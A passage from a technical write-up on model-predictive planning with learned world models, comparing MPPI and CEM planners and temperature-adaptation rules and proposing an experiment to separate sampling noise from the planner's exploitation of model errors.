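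Noise could also raise MPPI's adversarial rate, because a plan that drifts between iterations may solve a problem by luck at one iteration but fail at the end. This is probably not the main cause with JEPA-WM, where the round-trip check raised MPPI's success from 0.56 to 0.94. The check does not directly reduce sampling noise, so most of the failures it fixed were probably due to model errors.

MPPI sometimes does better than CEM on Wall. Fu and Ning tested both planners with their own DINO-based models. When the model predicted features for each image patch, MPPI succeeded 86.0% of the time and CEM 84.7%. When it predicted a single vector for the whole image, the rates were 89.3% and 74.7%. These models don't use the faulty position labels that the planner exploited in DINO-WM, so MPPI's larger losses in Tian and colleagues' test may depend on those labels or on the planner's settings.

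### Rules that adapt the temperature

Two published rules change λ in opposite directions. RC-MPPI raises it when recent predictions were wrong. Wang and colleagues lower it toward zero during each search, at a speed that depends on how evenly the weights are spread. They measure this with the normalized entropy

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_i w_i \log w_i}{\log M}$$

which is 1 for equal weights and 0 when one candidate has all the weight. After each update, the rule multiplies λ by a factor $\Gamma(\hat H)$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the weights are more even.

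In the steering example, $\hat H$ is 0.98 at λ = 10 and 0.35 at λ = 1. The rule would therefore cut λ quickly at first and more slowly once candidate A dominates, and it would never raise λ. But $\hat H$ depends only on predicted returns, so it is the same whether A is the best plan or the model overestimates its return.

The rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about the model. Wang and colleagues assume the model is exact, so noise is their only reason for caution. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, also plan with the correct dynamics, apart from random disturbances. They recommend first choosing a low enough temperature, then using enough candidates to control the noise. Neither approach accounts for errors in a learned model.

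RC-MPPI allows for model error, but it detects errors only from actions the robot has already taken. A temperature rule that prevents exploitation would need a sign of likely model error in the candidate plans, such as ensemble disagreement. An uncertainty penalty seems a better use of that information than a higher λ, because the penalty lowers the scores of the uncertain candidates, while a higher λ weakens the preference for every good plan.

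Prediction errors can also be used to correct the model. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) uses MPPI with a physics model for robot manipulation. When the robot keeps failing, a language model examines the log and revises the estimated masses and friction. If the estimates improve, the planner's scores become reliable again, whereas raising λ does not correct the model.

### An experiment that could settle the question

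The missing experiment would run the same MPPI search in a learned model and in the true simulator. Noise affects both searches, but only the one in the learned model can exploit errors in the dynamics. The earlier example, with one badly overrated plan in 1,000, shows what a benefit from a higher temperature would look like. The table gives the expected true return with unlimited candidates, which eliminates sampling noise.

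| λ | Searching with the flawed model | Searching with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A lower temperature is always better with the perfect model, but not with the flawed one. If the planner had only a few candidates, low temperatures would look bad with both models, and a researcher who ran the experiment without the simulator could mistake the noise for exploitation.

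A practical design could look like this:

1. Use Wall with DINO-WM and Cube with LeWorldModel, where CEM loses many plans. Add PointMaze as a control, since CEM lost none there.
2. In the simulator runs, encode the real final image of each candidate and score it with the same latent cost. The two searches then differ only in their dynamics.
3. Set λ to between one eighth and eight times the standard deviation of the predicted costs in the first batch. Record the effective sample size at every update.
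4. At each temperature, try 1, 6 and 30 updates, and 300 and 3,000 candidates. Run every combination with and without the correction to the original base distribution.
5. Keep the noise width, horizon, starting plan and safety penalties fixed.
6. Repeat each search with several random seeds to see how much the final plan varies through noise alone.
7. Execute the plan after every update, always from the same starting state and without replanning. Record the true return, the adversarial rate and the return gap, measured against that of random candidates.

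A benefit that appears only with the correction in step 4 would suggest that designers should restore the missing term before tuning λ.

The simulator runs take the most compute. On the 148 Wall problems, 300 candidates at each of 30 updates require about 1.3 million rollouts per setting. This is feasible for a simple navigation task, but tests on the robot arm may need to start with fewer problems.

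| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The best λ is higher with the learned model than with the simulator, even with many candidates | A higher temperature protects against model errors |
| The best λ is the same with both | A higher temperature only reduces noise |
| The return gap shrinks but the true return doesn't rise | The planner is less optimistic, but its plans are no better |
| Fewer updates at a low λ give the same true return | Stopping the search early works just as well |
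| The adversarial rate falls, but so does the number of problems solved at any iteration | The planner has fewer good plans to lose |

The strongest evidence that a higher temperature reduces exploitation would be a higher true return, a smaller return gap and a lower adversarial rate, all together. The advantage should also grow as the number of candidates rises from 300 to 3,000, because a larger search finds more overrated plans and has less noisy updates. If the advantage shrinks instead, noise in the updates was probably the main problem.

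Raising the temperature should be compared with early stopping, which also needs no new method. CEM's plans on Wall were best after only 11 of 30 iterations, and a higher temperature could produce a similar improvement at 30 iterations just by slowing the search. To be worth using, a higher temperature should beat the same planner stopped at its best iteration.

With 148 problems, the standard error of a success rate is about four percentage points, so researchers should compare temperatures on the same problems and count the problems that only one temperature solves. They should choose λ on a separate set of problems, because the best of many temperatures on the test set will look better than it is, just as the best of many candidates does.
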